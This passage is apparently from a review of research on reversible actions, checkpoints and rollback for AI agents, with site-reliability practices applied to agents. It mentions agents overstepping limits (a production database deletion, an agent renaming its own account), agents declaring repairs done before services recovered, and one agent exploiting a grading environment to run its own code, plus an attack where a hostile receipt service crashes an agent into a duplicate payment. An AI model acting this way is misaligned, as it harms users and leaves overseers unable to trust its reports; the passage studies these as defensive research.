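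The two sets of classes disagree most clearly about email. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Which class fits better depends on the error. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time if it arrives before the meeting, but it can't undo sending a list of salaries to the wrong person. A harness usually can't predict which kind of error an email will contain, so R4 is the safer default.

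### Acting first and repairing later

An early proposal was to let agents act and have people judge the results. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people find it hard to check code before it runs but much easier to check what it did. Their open-source software, GoEx, therefore relies on undo wherever possible. For example, it could copy an email before deleting it. To save storage, it could keep one restore point for several actions.

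When an action can't be undone, the user limits the damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it. A user might accept the risk of the agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to a bank account.

Judging results works only if someone sees them in time. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of an agent's actions may become visible only after the system has built further work on them. Deleting a Slack message, one of their examples of undo, also fails if somebody has already read it.

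*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. The system records a compensating action for each step and tracks which steps depend on others. If a flight becomes unavailable, the system can cancel only the bookings that depended on that flight. Chang and Geng report that it kept plans more consistent than models working alone when something unexpected happened. Their scenarios included a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, though a dinner plan is much easier to revise than a paid booking.

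Zhai and colleagues tested compensation when users changed their minds partway through a task. In one case, an agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. Their method, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request. It keeps everything before that action, reverses or compensates for what it can from there on, and makes a new plan. The table shows results for agents using DeepSeek-V3, with quality scored from 1 to 5 by another copy of a DeepSeek model.

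| Response to the new request | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carry on with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new request | 1.99 | 0 |

The Absorber did about as well as starting again while discarding far less work. But the test favoured it, because the new request always arrived right after the first action that needed compensating or was irreversible, so there was seldom more than one step to discard. Its benefit also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, compared with 2.08 for ignoring the user and 2.48 for starting again. The tools were simulated and already labelled by class, so the results don't show whether an agent could classify real tools or whether a real hotel would accept the cancellation.

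### Finding the way back before acting

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a program looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. For each tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tool could reverse the change, under what conditions, and what would be lost. When the agent proposes a call, the program searches these entries for a sequence of steps that would undo it and checks whether the current database meets the conditions for those steps.

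Each recovery step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ from 0 to 1. Exact inverses score close to 1, compensation scores less the more it loses, and irreversible effects score 0. The score of a whole recovery sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Three steps that score 1, 0.99 and 0.7 would therefore lead to a block.

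Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, which blocks some of an agent's calls, on τ²-bench with six models serving airline, retail and telecom customers. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.35 to 0.46, but the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54. On retail tasks, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The retail calls that POLAR blocked most often were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often have good reason to request.

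A further test casts doubt on whether recovery explains the airline gains. The airline entries contained no exact inverses, so when the researchers allowed only exact inverses, POLAR blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR could also use its other kinds of recovery. Weak agents may do better on these tasks when something stops them from changing bookings.

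Kang and colleagues never ran the recovery sequences, and they had no labels showing which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have caused harm. Their results show that a harness can require a recovery plan before an action, but not that the plans work or that the right actions get blocked.

### Who assigns the class

A tool's developer knows what it is supposed to do, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as affecting outside systems. The standard includes a warning not to rely on these hints unless the developer is trustworthy. The hints also don't cover how to undo an action, who may undo it or how long they have to do so.

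Waghmare and Sufi instead propose a shared registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, which they drafted with help from AI. They converted the tool authors' hints into the registry's classes and could compare the two for 481 tools. The registry and the hints differed on 118 of these. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent act without approval where the registry required it, and for 41 the reverse was true. The two differed on all 13 compensable tools in the comparison, because no combination of hints can mark a tool as compensable.

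These disagreements don't show which source is right, and nobody has measured the registry's accuracy. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools and were higher, meaning more cautious, for 67. But he is one of the registry's authors, and he approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. Some suggestions were wrong. For example, one put a browser search tool in R0, although the tool could also write its results to a file.

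A single class for each tool may be too crude. The "diff" command that wiped a website's database in July 2026 would have been harmless if it had been given the address of a disposable database. The registry therefore includes rules based on a call's inputs, and puts unrecognised calls in R4.

An agent could also classify its own actions, but the misunderstanding behind a bad action might lead the agent to classify that action as safe. An agent that believes it is working on a test database will probably consider a deletion harmless.

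### How an action's class changes

A deleted file that stays in a bin for 30 days can be restored on day 29 but may be permanently gone on day 31. The service, not the agent, determines the length of this recovery window. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, so the same request can now be undone during that time. An agent with permission to delete but not to restore still has to find a person who can restore the data before the window closes.

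Other people's work can shorten the time in which an agent's action can be safely undone. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also destroyed the new row. In another, a contributor saved a change in the version control system Git after the agent had saved its own. The usual undo command removed the contributor's change from the current version and left the agent's in place. A check for later changes prevented both errors by blocking the automatic undo, which leaves the decision to a person.

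Even whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and what was in the tab. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The tests were small and the researchers chose the cases, so the results can't show how often undo fails in practice, but they do show that a documented undo command doesn't guarantee that an action can be undone.

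### Asking first or undoing later

Letting agents act first makes sense only if their actions can be undone, and few researchers have built ways to do that. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, covers 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, or 6%, included any way to roll back a state or its effects, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

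The survey isn't exhaustive, and many of the works it covers, such as tests of memory retrieval, had no need for rollback. But Ding and colleagues searched specifically for research on rollback and related controls. Their count of 27 also combines three different abilities: correcting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last is the most useful after a wrong payment or deletion, and according to the survey, it is even rarer.

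Asking for permission before an action avoids the need to be able to undo it, but can cause many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, all by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the policy, the agents would have requested approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times they would have if they had simply asked before every change. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have needed no approval.

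The classes may have prevented so few interruptions because exact undo is uncommon. The registry covers different tools from those in the recorded runs, but only 31 of its 203 tools that change anything are restorable, and 115 are irreversible. If real tools are similar, better labels won't let agents do much more on their own. Tool makers would have to add delays, cancellation functions and saved copies, as Zhai and colleagues also recommend.

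Where undo does exist, whether to rely on it depends on when people are better at spotting errors. Suppose reviewing an action takes equal effort before and afterwards. Let $b$ be the share of errors that a person misses beforehand, and $m$ the share that they miss afterwards or find too late. If an error costs $u$ to undo and does harm $H$ when nobody undoes it, acting first is better when

$$(1-m)u + mH < bH$$

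Suppose an error costs $5 to undo and does $500 of harm if it isn't prevented or undone. Suppose also that a person misses 20% of errors when reviewing actions beforehand but only 10% when reviewing them afterwards. The average error then costs $100 if the agent asks first and $54.50 if it acts first. But if the person finds half of the detected errors too late to undo them, acting first costs about $277 per error. GoEx's approach therefore needs prompt reviews as well as a working undo.

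For an irreversible action, $m$ is 1, so asking first is better whenever the person would catch any errors. Asking does little to prevent errors if the person approves everything out of habit, as the Citigroup trader did with hundreds of warnings. A harness can keep approval requests rare by letting the agent take restorable actions without approval. It can also make the requests easier to judge by showing the exact recipient, amount or database that the action would affect.

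## Checkpoints and rollback put to the test

An agent can safely take restorable actions without approval only if something has saved the earlier state and can bring it back. A restore can easily undo too little, or undo so much that it deletes other people's later work. Researchers first worked on this problem for server operators, and more recently for agents.

### Undo for operators

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an undo system for email servers. They cite estimates that operators' errors cause roughly 20% to 50% of system outages. Suppose an operator sets up a spam filter wrongly and it discards genuine mail for a day. Restoring the previous night's backup would remove the bad filter but lose the day's mail. Brown and Patterson's method avoids this in three steps:

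1. Rewind: the system returns the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the error.
2. Repair: the operator fixes the cause in any way they like.
3. Replay: the system repeats what users have done since the snapshot.

A separate program makes replay possible by recording each request before the mail server handles it. It records what the user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than the changes the server made in response, so the repaired server can handle the same request correctly the second time.

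Some results will differ from what people have already seen. For example, the corrected filter might remove a message that its recipient read yesterday, so the system puts a note in the mailbox to explain the change. Bounced messages are harder to handle because the sender may have already reacted. The system therefore tells the sender at once that delivery has failed but will be retried, and typically waits four hours before making the failure final, which gives the operator time to recover.

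Brown and Patterson tested the system with simulated traffic for 10,000 users at the busiest time of day. The system added 484 milliseconds to the median mail-reading session. After correcting for a software bug, they estimated that a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of requests. Replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as the requests originally arrived, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay.

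Rewinding took nearly ten minutes, although the storage device could restore a snapshot in eight seconds. The fast method destroyed all later snapshots, so an operator who had chosen the wrong snapshot couldn't return to a later one. Brown and Patterson chose the slower method so that the undo could be reversed.

No human operators took part in that test. Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) later evaluated the tool with human participants and found that it benefited dependability, though some of its behaviour needed improvement.

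### How AgentRewind works

Users' requests are usually still worth carrying out after a repair. An agent's later actions may not be, because they may follow from its error. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, therefore discard them and let the agent continue differently from an earlier point:

1. After every model call and tool call, the harness saves the files in the agent's working folder and records the matching context.
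2. If the agent decides that it is stuck, it can request a list of up to 80 restore points, with a summary of what happened after each.
3. The agent chooses one and writes a note about what failed and what to try instead.
4. The harness restores the files and the context to that point and adds the note to the context. It copies the earlier tool results from its records, so it doesn't repeat the actions that produced them.
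5. The agent continues from there, and can rewind again as often as it likes.

To test this, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. Whenever an agent submits its work, a program describes the first unmet requirement. A run ends when the agent meets all the requirements or fails the same one five times in a row. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

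| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Start again with a record of earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Carry on, with a second model blocking actions it judges unsafe | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

One task shows why rolling back partway can beat starting over. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue image files, including six deliberately damaged ones that it had to leave unchanged. All the runs described here used GPT-5.4 mini.

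The agent that carried on repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files. It made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that started again got the originals back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent also used the wrong setting, but it returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program and finished the task with the repairs intact.

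The benchmark suits rollback because many of its tasks include ordinary operations that their own tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the advantage was much smaller. AgentRewind completed 74 tasks, compared with 70 for carrying on and 63 for starting again. For GPT-5.4 mini on MettleBench, AgentRewind's gain in completed tasks over starting again was not statistically significant.

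Zhuang and colleagues also don't report how much time, storage or text the rewinds required. They set no limit on steps or on tokens, the units of text that models process. Connecting AgentRewind to a new harness took 150 to 300 lines of code.

### Why a partial restore can do harm

Zhuang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with one part of AgentRewind switched off at a time.

| What a rewind restores or adds | Tasks completed |
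|---|---|
| Files, context and a note | 87.8% |
| Files and a note, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and a note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Carrying on without any rewinds completed 62.2%, so two of the three partial versions were worse than having no undo at all.

If the harness restores only the context, the files still contain changes that are missing from the agent's history. The agent may treat a damaged file as intact or be confused by a half-finished change it has no record of. The note can help, but only with changes the agent mentioned in it.

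If the harness restores only the files, it creates the opposite mismatch. The agent's context still describes work that no longer exists, so the agent may skip a step it now has to repeat. This did less harm in the experiment, perhaps because the context also contained the agent's decision to rewind.

Without the note, the files match the context, but the agent has no record of why it went back. The researchers had also set the model to always choose the most likely next word, so it would have tended to repeat the choices that had failed.

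### How often to save

AgentRewind saves after every step, which is practical when the state is a folder of files. Saving a large database or a whole machine can take much longer. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) shows how to balance time spent saving against work lost in a failure.

Let $T_s$ be the time one save takes, $T_f$ the average time between failures, and $T_c$ the time between saves. Saving takes up a share of about $T_s/T_c$ of the running time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and so wastes about $T_c/2$ of work, which adds a share of $T_c/(2T_f)$. The total is lowest when the two shares are equal:

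$$T_c = \sqrt{2\,T_s\,T_f}$$

If a save takes 10 seconds and failures come every 2,000 seconds on average, the best interval between saves is 200 seconds. Saving and lost work then each take about 5% of the time. The total rises from 10% to about 21% if saves come every 50 seconds or every 800 seconds. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the rule behind this calculation for fifty years.

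Young assumed that someone notices a failure almost as soon as it happens, which is reasonable for a crash but not for a latent error. If an error stays hidden for 30 minutes and the harness saves every 200 seconds, nine checkpoints will contain the error. A harness that keeps only the latest checkpoint then has no error-free state to restore.

At that spacing, reaching back 30 minutes takes ten checkpoints, and reaching back a month would take about 13,000. Brown and Patterson's storage device could keep only 31 snapshots, so they spaced them unevenly. Up to 20 covered the past day, and the rest were further apart, reaching back as far as a month. To reach a moment between two snapshots, their system restored the earlier one and replayed requests up to the chosen time.

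For agents, the number of steps before an error is noticed matters as well as the time. Errors in the CUA-Recovery benchmark surfaced a median of 17 steps after the root cause, so a harness that keeps checkpoints from only the last ten steps would often have deleted the state it needs. Even with older checkpoints, noticing an error late is still a problem, because rolling back further discards more good work.

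### A payment made twice

The checkpoints described so far cover only what the harness controls. AgentRewind doesn't reverse requests to outside services, and an agent that returns to a point before such a request may send it again.

Payment services have a standard defence against accidental repeat payments. The program that requests a payment attaches a unique identifier, and if the same identifier arrives twice, the service pays only once. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this defence can fail when an agent creates the identifier.

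In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent creates an identifier for the transfer, and the bank sends the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The harness restores the agent to just before the transfer. The agent requests the payment again with a new identifier, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Bob could repeat the trick, and each payment would look legitimate in the bank's records.

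An ordinary program can save an identifier and send exactly the same request after a restart, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. Small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text, even at settings meant to make the output repeatable. A restored agent may therefore repeat its plan but change the identifier that would have protected the user.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with the Claude Code harness, the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Ten runs of one arranged scenario show that the fault is real but not how common it is.

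Rolling back an agent can also restore an approval it has already used. Suppose an agent deletes one customer's data with a manager's approval. A dishonest employee could then restore the agent to the moment after the approval and have it delete another customer's data with the same permission. This attack worked in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service also kept a list of used approvals.

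The researchers surveyed 12 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all of them. Users of CrewAI reported emails going out twice, and users of n8n reported repeated charges after retries. Google warns in its framework's documentation that a rewind can't undo outside effects. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. However, the reports cover different kinds of faults, and some involve tools that ran twice when no checkpoint had been restored.

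The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a record outside the agent of its irreversible tool calls. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with that record. If the payment had the same recipient and amount, ACRFence would return the bank's earlier reply without paying again. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. It would also warn the agent before the agent reused an approval that had already been used.

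Zheng, Yang and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published the proposal, and they acknowledge that the model that does the comparing could make mistakes. For example, a user might intend to pay Bob $500 twice, and the two requests would look the same as an accidental repeat.

### When a restore is safe

A payment may therefore depend on information that is missing from both the restored files and the text of the request. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out what information a harness needs before it restores an agent, splits a run into alternatives (a fork) or combines two branches (a merge).

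Their example is an agent that buys one laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises payment to supplier R. Then it returns to the checkpoint to compare supplier L with R. A harness that checked only the restored files might ask for approval again, or let the agent pay L as well.

To prevent this, the harness needs a record that the agent can't edit. The record must show which results the task still requires, which calls refer to the same action, what the harness has already authorised, and which rules apply to calls still in progress when the change happens. Zheng, Song and colleagues prove that a list of past calls and approvals isn't enough unless it also records the links between them. Without those links, the harness couldn't determine whether "approve the purchase" referred to the old purchase or a new one.

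The checker lists every permitted way to finish the task and removes those that could make a required result unreachable. If none remain, it rejects the change and gives a proof that no safe way exists.

Two plans can each be safe on their own but impossible to keep available together. In one example, a normal software release needs approval before deployment, while an emergency release needs deployment first and a report afterwards. If the agent deploys first, it can no longer finish the normal plan within the rules. If the harness forbids deploying first, the agent can't start the emergency plan. The checker therefore rejects a workflow that has to keep both available.

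The researchers checked the central proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The guarantee applies only if someone has already described the task's permitted steps and results. Describing them in advance is realistic for purchasing, but much less so for an open-ended request such as fixing whatever is wrong with a website.

### Rolling back long-term memory

Some agents keep information about their users between sessions, and an error in it can mislead the agent long after the conversation that produced it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a copy of the agent's whole memory after every change. A user can then ask in ordinary language to return to an earlier version, such as the one before an update about a move to New York.

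Restoring an old copy worked much better than telling the model to ignore what it had learned since. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, an agent using Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.1 out of 100 with ChronoMem. It scored 2.3 with only an instruction to behave as though the later updates had not happened, and 28.9 when it searched its memory for relevant passages without a rollback.

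ChronoMem had difficulty choosing the right version, picking exactly the intended one for 20.5% of requests on LoCoMo and 33.4% on a second benchmark, according to the results table (the text gives 39.4% for the second). A neighbouring version often contains the same facts, which may be why the answers improved more than one would expect from these figures.

A wrong choice can be hard to undo because ChronoMem deletes all later versions after a rollback. Brown and Patterson had accepted a ten-minute rewind to avoid that risk. ChronoMem does keep a log of memory changes, which someone might be able to use to rebuild a lost version. It would be safer to show the user the chosen version before restoring it and to keep the later ones. ChronoMem also doesn't undo actions the agent took based on a false memory.

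### What coding tools save

Several coding tools offer checkpoints, but their documentation describes large gaps.

| Tool | What its checkpoints cover | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Changes made with its file-editing tools | Generally omits changes made by shell commands |
| Kiro | Files changed with its built-in editing tools | Omits changes made by shell commands or MCP tools, and a restore can erase a person's later edits |
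| Cursor (documentation from July 2025) | The agent's changes to the code | Omits manual edits, and Cursor deletes old checkpoints automatically |
| Agentforce | A checkpoint after each tool use, including commands | Requires the version control system Git |

In its guide for developers, Anthropic adds that, except in certain cases, Claude Code's file checkpoints don't track edits by subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. The lack of tracking for shell commands is more serious, because agents can use them to move, overwrite or delete many files at once. Untracked shell commands caused the loss of the 48,218 live files in September 2026.

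Kiro takes a snapshot when the agent edits a file. If a person then improves the same file by hand, restoring the checkpoint removes that work too. Cursor tells its users that checkpoints "are not version control" and that they should use Git for a permanent history.

Salesforce, which makes Agentforce, comes closest to AgentRewind by saving copies of the project's files after commands as well as edits. But those copies can't restore a remote database, so they wouldn't have helped PocketOS.

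### Returning with the same plan

A restore also doesn't change the agent's reasons for acting. This helps explain why the annotator in Wang and colleagues' study thought a restore alone would have saved only 35 of 95 failed runs.

Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and gave the agent another chance from the same state, telling it that it had failed repeatedly and should try a different approach. It completed 8% of the tasks when it could only carry on and 30% when it could rewind. Even with rewinding, 35 of the 50 runs still failed.

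If an agent blames the wrong step for a failure, the note it carries back brings that mistake into an otherwise clean state. The tests also made errors easier to notice than they usually are, because a program described an unmet requirement after each rejected submission. An agent working in a company may have no such program, so it may see no reason to rewind.

Young noted that computer failures often cluster because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. Brown and Patterson put a repair between the rewind and the replay for the same reason, and an agent also needs a repair before it resumes. In the renamed-account run, an operator could have restored the account and the agent's context, then removed the agent's administrator rights before letting it continue. The agent might still have planned to rename itself, but the chat service would have rejected the change.

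## Site reliability engineering applied to agents

Restoring a checkpoint and removing an agent's administrator rights can fix one run. A company whose agents work every day also needs rules about how many failures to accept, how fast changes may spread and when to stop them. Firms that run large websites already have such rules for ordinary software. Site reliability engineering, which Google developed, applies software engineering to keeping live services working, and its methods assume that some changes will go wrong.

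### Error budgets

Google doesn't try to build services that never fail. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its book on site reliability engineering, argues that a small gain in reliability can cost a hundred times as much as the previous one. Users may not notice it, because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does. If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so Google would make the improvement only if it cost less than that.

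The owners of a service therefore choose a target, called a service level objective, and treat the difference between it and 100% as an error budget. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Google's services run in many places and rarely fail everywhere at once, so Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes. A service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and has a daily target of 99.99% can fail 250 requests a day.

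Developers can release new versions while some of the error budget is left. Once failures have used it up, releases stop and engineers work on testing and resilience instead. This gives developers who want to release often a reason to test carefully. Google notes that the arrangement works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a release.

A company could apply the same rule to an agent's freedom to act. An agent that had used up its budget would need approval for every change until someone fixed the cause. At Google, a network outage also counts against the budget, so under this rule an agent could lose some of its freedom because of a failure it didn't cause.

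### Outages that follow changes

Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, reports that most outages of Google's services result from deploying a change. Ilmo, in *My notes on the SRE book*, gives Google's figure as roughly 70%. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, cite a study of another large cloud service, where bugs in code and configuration caused 39.5% of severe incidents. Deployment problems caused another 13.2%, so the share due to changes may be higher than 39.5%.

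These numbers come mostly from firms' own records, and each firm decides what counts as an outage and as its cause. They also don't show how risky a single change is. A firm that makes thousands of changes a day could trace most of its outages to changes even if nearly every change was harmless. But the numbers are a good reason to put checks around changes, especially when agents can make them quickly. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 43% of code changes made by AI needed debugging after reaching live systems.

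The usual protection is a staged release, in which a change first reaches a small group, called the canary. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* recommends phased releases and experiments on 1% of users as ways to save the error budget for faster launches. Suppose a faulty release breaks every request it handles, and an automatic rollback removes it after 30 minutes. It would use 69% of a 43.2-minute budget if it reached everyone, but only about 0.7% if it reached 1% of users.

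After an outage, engineers hold a blameless review, in which they look for the conditions that let an error do damage. They don't look for someone to punish, so that people will be willing to report what they did. An agent has no job to lose, but a review can still go wrong if it stops at the agent's explanation of its error. After the PocketOS deletion, reviewers would need to ask why the token had such broad permissions and why the backups were stored with the data. Engineers can also use what they learn to write instructions for the next outage. According to Ilmo, Google's engineers repaired outages about three times as fast with such instructions as when they improvised.

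### Editing 10,000 customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to put the phone numbers of 10,000 customers into one format and remove duplicate records. It could apply these methods as follows:

1. **Dry run.** The agent's script lists every change it would make without making any. A separate program rejects the list if it includes any other field.
2. **Narrow credentials.** The agent gets a temporary key that can edit phone numbers and mark duplicates, but can't erase anything. The key stops working after 100 records.
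3. **Canary.** The harness saves the old values, and the agent edits 100 records chosen at random.
4. **Waiting period.** Nothing else changes until the other programs that use phone numbers have run on the new ones.
5. **Independent check.** A program that the agent didn't write compares the edited records with the originals, and a person looks at some of them.
6. **Wider release.** The agent edits 1,000 more records, then the rest, with a wait and a check after each stage. If a check finds too many errors, the harness restores the old values, except where someone has edited a record since.
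7. **Delayed deletion.** Duplicates disappear from the staff's screens at once, but the database keeps them for 30 days.

Now suppose the script damages any number that has an extension, and 2% of records have one. The chance that at least one of them is in the canary is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%$$

If the check finds the damage, the company has to repair about two records instead of 200. But if the check detects only half of the damaged numbers, the chance of catching the fault falls to about 63%. Choosing the records at random also matters, because the first 100 in the database might belong to the oldest customers, none of whom gave an extension.

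A canary of 100 records would probably miss a rarer fault. If the fault affects 0.1% of records, or ten in all, the canary has only about a 10% chance of including one of them. After the next 1,000 records, the chance rises to roughly two thirds. To have a 95% chance, the canary would need more than 2,500 records, over a quarter of the database.

For a job like this, Google would count the share of records processed correctly. A target of 99.9% would allow ten wrong records in 10,000, but a canary of 100 can't show that the agent will meet it. If the agent were going to get 3% of all records wrong, affecting 300 customers, the canary would still have about a 5% chance of containing no errors. The later stages therefore need the same checks as the first.

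A canary can miss a delayed fault, however many records it includes. If only the billing program can't read the new format, and it runs at the end of the month, all 10,000 records could seem fine after a one-day wait. The company could wait a month, or run the billing program on the canary records in a test mode. Google lists the size and length of a canary trial among the questions that developers and reliability engineers usually have to negotiate.

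### Agents that repair live services

Some agents do operations work themselves. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system that detects failures in a cloud service, diagnoses them and repairs them without a person. Its main safety rule is that a repair must not leave the service worse than before. The system measures the severity of a state $s$ by adding up the active alerts $A$, the broken service targets $V$ and the unhealthy machines $L$, each with a weight:

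$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity has risen, an undo agent reverses the changes by working back through a recorded list, without making any decisions of its own. Otherwise, the changes stay. STRATUS also refuses any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For instance, when the repairing agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume.

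Chen and colleagues prove that a completed repair or undo never leaves severity above its starting level. But severity can rise in between, and customers would experience those worse states. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The proof also assumes that every undo is exact, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve for an application's own data and for effects on outside systems.

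STRATUS was tested on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which an agent must repair a simulated cloud service that has been deliberately broken. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems on AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next best agent. It solved only 2 when limited to one repair attempt per problem, and 3 when it could try again but not undo its failed repairs. These numbers are rough because there were so few problems, but the gap suggests that retries helped mainly because each one started from a state that earlier attempts hadn't damaged.

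On ITBench, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems, while the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. This result is weaker than it looks because, in eight of the problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failing parts of the service, and the benchmark's faults did not return after a restart. Chen and colleagues say restarting might not work on a real service, where a wrong setting or a broken disk would still be there afterwards.

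Some of the same researchers built SREGym, which has 90 problems and hides its fault-injection tools from the agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of failures, but only 61.1% when minor, unrelated faults occurred at the same time. Claude Code, with the same model, repaired about 76% either way. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors, STRATUS repaired 59.0% without the extra faults and 30.8% with them.

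In the runs without extra faults, STRATUS also repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. Agents sometimes matched a symptom to a common remedy and sometimes kept trying until something worked. These repairs are useful in an emergency, but the cause may still be there after the alert has cleared.

### Repairs that don't last

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with stricter checks. After each repair, a program sent the service new traffic, then restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again. It also checked that the agent had made only permitted changes. Ten models attempted 20 tasks at different reasoning settings, in 3,000 runs. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its runs.

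Agents often failed even when they had found the right repair. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference solution, but only 59% of these runs passed. In about half of the failures, the agent declared the job finished before the service had recovered. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, most often because it had moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time. The pass rate was 4.6 percentage points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

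Agents that made no further changes after completing all the steps passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made more. Some of the gap may come from agents that kept working because the service was still failing. Still, a harness could easily block an agent from making changes once a repair is in place, then monitor the service for a fixed time before lifting the block.

The limits on an agent's permissions need testing too. In an earlier version of one task, an agent found a flaw in the environment that let it run its own code on the machine that graded it.

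Tian and colleagues tested agents under a heavier load, with about 60 faults introduced in an hour, around six active at a time, and the agent called every two minutes. The best method scored 41.3 out of 100 on their benchmark, earning most of its points for grouping alerts and finding causes. A program with fixed rules and no language model came second. In the main runs, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

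Some agents also did harm, and with the worst one, users experienced 50% more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened. The best agent reduced them by 23%. The researchers meant the test to be harder than ordinary operations, so most faults lasted only four to twelve minutes. They also used the cheaper models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The results show how agents perform when they have little time to recover, but not how often the strongest models would repair a fault that lasts for hours.

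People may still be much better than agents at repairing faults safely. Fu and colleagues cite *DBA-Bench*, a 2026 test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. The gap could be smaller with newer models or in systems other than databases.

### What operators report and require

Amazon and Microsoft both offer agents for operations work, and some companies report good results with their own. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud services, describes one agent, KRCA, that cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months. Another, XiHe, assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find their causes by 25.8%. A third, DualLane, still had a 7.1% rate of errors caused by the agent after more than a year. All these results were reported by the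 companies that built the agents, and nobody has independently repeated them.

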